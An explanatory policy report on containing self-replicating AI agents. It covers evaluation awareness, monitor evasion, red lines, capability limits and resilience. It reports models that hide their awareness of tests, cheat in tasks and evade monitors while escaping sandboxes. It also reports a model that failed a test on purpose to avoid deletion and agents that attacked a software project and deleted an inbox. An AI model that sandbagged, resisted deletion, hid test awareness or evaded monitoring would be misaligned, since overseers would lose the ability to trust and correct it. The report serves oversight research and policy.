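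It is harder to know whether a model behaves the same way outside the test, because it may recognize that it is being tested. A pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an evaluation in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese summary of AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Constantin's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (2026) reports that Neo Research found the same ability in two other companies' models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

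A model may consider whether it is being tested without acting on that thought. Anthropic looks for signs inside the model that it treats a situation as a test, and scores them from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the signs are connected to a concrete choice the model made. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts scored 6 or more, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much better or worse this awareness made the model behave.

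Some experiments suggest that models behave better when they know they are being tested. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that removing a model's awareness of the test increased covert harmful behaviour and adding awareness reduced it. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Claude models a task with a deliberate opportunity to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment measured agent behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice's results are tentative because peralice did the work in a couple of days and compared the models in a single environment.

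OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the other direction in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. All six models they studied did worse in safety tests than when making comparable decisions in real use, such as how to respond to a warning or restriction. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions.

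This may explain peralice's result, because the added line revealed both that it was a test and what it was measuring. It also means that a regulator can't correct for evaluation awareness with a fixed safety margin, since the error can be in either direction.

A model can also do real harm because it thinks it is in a test. AISI investigated the incident in which an agent running on Mythos 5 attacked a public software project. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that, in repeated simulations of the incident, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even if the model appears to think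 nothing is real.

A model can also fail a capability test on purpose. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes a model that worked out all the correct answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, though nobody had instructed it to preserve itself. A successful replication proves that an agent has the ability, but an agent that fails may have it too. Such tests can therefore justify banning a model but are much weaker grounds for clearing one.

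Testers can't rely on models to reveal when they suspect a test either. According to IAPS, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified 80% of evaluations but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. Apollo Research (2026) expects more capable models to be better at concealing that awareness.

Inspectors could avoid part of this problem by examining the software around an agent to see what the agent can reach. This check doesn't depend on the model's cooperation. An agent with no access to model weights, no means of payment and no way to connect to outside computers can't install a copy of itself elsewhere, however skilled or deceptive it is. The software can still have flaws, as OpenAI's package store did.

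### Detecting a breach and acting on it

Developers often use another AI agent to monitor a deployed agent by reading its actions and written reasoning. AISI found that both are becoming less informative. In a simulation, agents tried to escape a sandbox while a monitor watched only their actions. In the sandbox with the weakest protection, 45% of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The version of Mythos 5.2 that AISI tested lacked the usual safeguards but still refused in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs.

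Written reasoning may also reveal less than it used to. 凤凰网 reports that GPT-6 Astra needs no written working to solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best model in AISI's tests could do this only for problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes.

Replication may be easier to detect than other misbehaviour. The monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that required the most complex actions, and AISI thinks monitoring remains useful when behaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning. An agent that breaks into a server, moves more than 100 gigabytes and starts a large model would probably meet both conditions, but a small model that moves between household devices might meet neither.

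No one is required to monitor an open-weight agent running on a private computer. Officials would depend on cloud companies to notice unusual customers and on victims to notice intruders. An AI researcher quoted in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) predicted that verifying compliance with red lines would be "a nightmare". The study's participants, many of whom worked at leading AI companies, were divided on whether red lines are effective governance, and even supporters expected problems putting them into practice.

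Someone must then be able to stop the agent. The programmer can stop the helpers, and a cloud company can close the account of an owner whose agents multiply too far. An agent on hacked servers is harder to stop because each server has a different owner. The agent in Air and colleagues' demonstration reached four countries in under three hours, probably faster than those countries' police forces could agree on a response. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Casper and Mindermann (2026) conclude that no single actor can ensure agents are safe, because responsibility is spread across developers, the organisations that deploy agents, cloud companies and open-source projects.

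Penalties could make these people act sooner. A company that thinks only about money will comply when

chance of detection × penalty > gain from the breach

If breaking a limit earns $50 million and officials detect one violation in ten, the penalty has to exceed $500 million to deter violations. Better detection allows lower penalties. But a penalty deters only people who expect to be held responsible, so a ban must specify whether the developer, the owner or the person who gave the instruction is liable.

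### The case for a hard limit

A hard limit is easier to apply than a general duty to be careful, because people only have to decide whether a model crosses the line, not weigh its benefits against its risks. One participant in the interview study called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A hard limit doesn't allow for circumstances that might justify an exception, but it is also harder for a company to reinterpret when a competitor is ahead.

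Countries may also find such a rule easier to agree on. Governments that disagree about how fast AI should develop could still agree that agents must not spread through strangers' computers. This advantage depends on the rule's wording, because an unauthorised agent running on somebody's server is a much more definite event than the crossing of an abstract threshold such as "autonomous self-improvement". The same participants pointed out that such thresholds are hard to measure, and one observed that even a compiler, which turns a programmer's code into instructions for a machine, does some optimisation of its own.

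The main argument for a hard limit is that people may not be able to correct a mistake. Suppose reviewers judge dangerous models case by case and wrongly approve one in 50. After 20 models, the chance of at least one wrong approval is 33%. If the harm is reversible, they can withdraw the model and improve the process. But a single wrong approval could cause irreversible harm if the AI system can replicate reliably. *The AI Risk Spectrum* argues that shutting down servers or monitoring the use of a developer's service no longer works at that point.

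A hard limit wouldn't remove this risk, since inspectors could misjudge whether a model crosses the line, but it would give them a narrower question to answer and fewer ways to get it wrong. The argument also depends on people being unable to remove the replicating agents later, which sceptics of rogue replication doubt.

### Objections to capability limits

A limit on the ability to replicate would outlaw models already in use, because open-weight models have copied themselves in tests. Reason magazine raised the same objection to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Replication also takes only ordinary skills. An agent that maintains a company's computers has to rent servers, install software and start programs, and if it can install a model for a customer, it can probably install a copy of itself.

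Legislators could exempt existing models and judge the whole system, including its locks and permissions. A maintenance agent would then comply if a reliable lock stopped it from copying itself without approval. This would keep the useful agent legal, but it would turn the capability limit into a rule about permissions. It also wouldn't help with open-weight models, whose users can remove the lock.

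A law cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. Casper and Mindermann estimate that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the ability. After a closed model first shows a dangerous ability, governments may have only that long to agree on rules for open-weight releases. Casper and Mindermann recommend testing a model before release by retraining it for harm, as a malicious user might. They also recommend filtering dangerous material out of the training data, which is currently the hardest safeguard to remove.

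Filtering training data probably works better for weapons than for self-replication. A developer can leave out papers on how to make a virus more dangerous without losing much that ordinary users need, but leaving out everything about installing software and renting servers would ruin a coding agent. For self-replication, securing the computers an agent might break into may be more practical than removing its knowledge.

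Rivals may also break a limit, and how tempted they are depends on what it restricts. A country that secretly broke a limit on AI research could gain a lead. It would gain much less from an agent that nobody can control, which might spread to its own computers. A narrow ban on uncontrolled replication is therefore more likely to hold than a ban on advanced AI. But a state might want an agent that spreads only through an enemy's networks, and it could develop one in secret. Tracking AI chips, as MIRI's draft treaty proposes, would help reveal large training runs but not a small model that runs on television boxes.

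Finally, a ban on one ability may do little against a system far more capable than people. Such a system might not need to copy itself without permission. If it earned enough money for its owners, they would pay for more copies, as in the second case. It could also do great harm from a single data centre.

Supporters of red lines can answer that a second line, on self-improvement, would stop companies from reaching such a system. But AI already writes code and runs evaluations for the companies that build it, so this line would have to separate partial from full automation. A company could keep the process formally under human control, without slowing it much, by having a person approve everything the AI proposed. An alternative is to set the threshold on general performance, such as how well an agent runs a small business for several months. That would limit dangerous systems directly but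 also forbid many useful ones.

### What other limits would reduce

Other measures act on different parts of the hazard, and the evidence for them varies.

| Measure | What it mainly reduces | Evidence so far | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower permissions | Hazard rate and severity | OpenAI's production instructions and software cut attempts to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold in a preliminary test | Attackers set their own agents' permissions |
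| Approval for irreversible actions | Hazard rate | Claude Code testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands; an automated check blocked 89% | People approve too readily |
| Limits on numbers | Exposure | Team size had mixed effects in experiments; no trial of a cap | Each agent can do more work |
| A mix of models | Shared failure | Simulations with illustrative numbers, and large differences between models in experiments | More models to secure |
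| Shutdown powers | How long harm continues | Hugging Face locked agents out; OpenAI's staff had earlier let a suspicious run continue | Someone must notice the harm and control the machine |
| General capability limits | Hazard rate and severity | Newer models complete attacks that earlier ones could not; no trial of an international limit | Countries must agree and comply |
| Societal resilience | Severity | Software fixes and isolation block some routes for worms; no overall measurement | Some harm is irreversible |

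Narrower permissions have the best direct evidence, though OpenAI changed instructions and software together in its test, so the result doesn't show how much the permissions alone achieved. In their report, Casper and Mindermann list ten principles for managing agents, including "least privilege" (giving an agent only the permissions its task requires), human oversight, and the ability to interrupt an agent. They also find that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, which suggests that developers need stronger incentives as well as new techniques.

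A small accident shows the difference between these principles. Krueger, in *AI agents could pose a risk to humanity*, recounts how an OpenClaw agent began deleting the inbox of Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, who had to run to her computer to stop it. Interrupting the agent limited the damage. If the agent had only had permission to archive messages, it could not have deleted any.

Requiring approval only for irreversible actions would also reduce the number of requests. In Anthropic's sample of tool calls, 0.8% were irreversible. At that rate, an agent would ask for approval about 8 times in 1,000 steps. People might then read each request more carefully, though Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session. For the worst actions, making them impossible, as Nagaraj and Lee propose, is safer than asking a person to approve them.

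A cap on the number of agents would directly reduce exposure only if the remaining agents did no extra work. *Law at the Speed of AI* suggests setting a single rate of escalation for a whole group of agents, so that creating more agents does not allow more escalations. Payments could be limited in the same way. If a company's agents were allowed a combined 100 payments an hour, the total would stay the same whether the company ran ten agents or a thousand. Population pacing would similarly limit how many agents cooperate, but nobody has tested whether it prevents harm.

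Using several models makes total failure less likely but partial failures more frequent. If the 1,000 agents with one shared flaw in the earlier example were split evenly across four models, each with its own independent 1% chance of a flaw, the chance that all 1,000 fail would drop to one in 100 million. But the chance that at least 250 fail would rise from 1% to about 4%, and the average number of failures would stay at 10. A hospital that can run safely on three quarters of its agents would benefit from using several models. It would gain less against a worm like Guan and colleagues', which adapts to each target.

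People can't use a shutdown power until they notice a problem. If a company needs ten days to discover an intruder and an hour to shut it down, cutting the hour to a minute will barely shorten the incident, so better monitoring would help far more.

### Limit capability or prepare for it?

David Krueger, who researches AI safety at the University of Montreal, thinks rules on how people use agents are worth having but insufficient. Krueger suggests that AI systems should have clear, narrow purposes and evidence that they are fit for those purposes. Companies could also publish statistics showing whether people use the systems for anything else. But people use AI even when they don't trust it, and the software that turns a chatbot into an agent is open source, as are many powerful models. Krueger concludes that countries should agree on enforceable limits on AI capabilities and development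 before agents become self-sufficient as well as autonomous.

This approach has a practical advantage. Inspectors could visit every organisation that trains leading models, whereas far too many organisations run agents for inspectors to visit them all. However, Krueger doesn't specify a threshold or explain who would enforce it. He also points to Moltbook, a website where AI agents post messages to each other, and argues that no test can represent the constantly changing social environment that agents meet there. If he is right, a capability limit that relied on testing single agents would miss the dangers that arise in such environments. A limit on the scale of training wouldn't need these tests, but it would also stop some harmless models from being built.

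In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect very capable models to remain widely available, so they want defences that work even when a dangerous model is in circulation. They call resilience the most neglected of these defences and say it must become central. They think AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on progress in capabilities. They criticise opponents of the industry who rely mainly on slowing that progress, but accept that slowing the pace of change can provide valuable time.

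*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) made an earlier version of this case. It argued that controlling which systems people develop becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such control blocks good uses along with bad ones. It divided resilience into measures that avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy its effects. A hospital facing a replicating agent could avoid some attacks by keeping its medical equipment off the internet, defend against others by installing software fixes, and remedy the damage by restoring its records from a backup. But a backup can't make stolen records private again. Resilience is weakest against irreversible harms like this, which are also the ones with the strongest case for prevention.

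The evidence for resilience is mostly indirect. Casper and Mindermann made it a separate part of their research agenda in 2026 because growing numbers of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. Those incidents show that resilience is needed, but not that it works. Kapoor and colleagues present a research programme but have not yet measured how much harm any particular preparation would prevent.

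Krueger and Kapoor's group both accept that powerful models are widely available, so they disagree mainly about future models. Preventing a model's development is worth large sacrifices if it could do irreversible harm on a scale that no preparation would contain. But if harm grows gradually, organisations can learn from early incidents, and a broad capability limit would deprive society of many benefits for less protection.

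The two approaches can also support each other, because the value of a delay depends on how people use it. If a hospital replaces a quarter of its remaining outdated machines each year, then after a two-year delay it will have 56% of the original number when the dangerous model arrives, while a hospital that replaces none will be as vulnerable as before.
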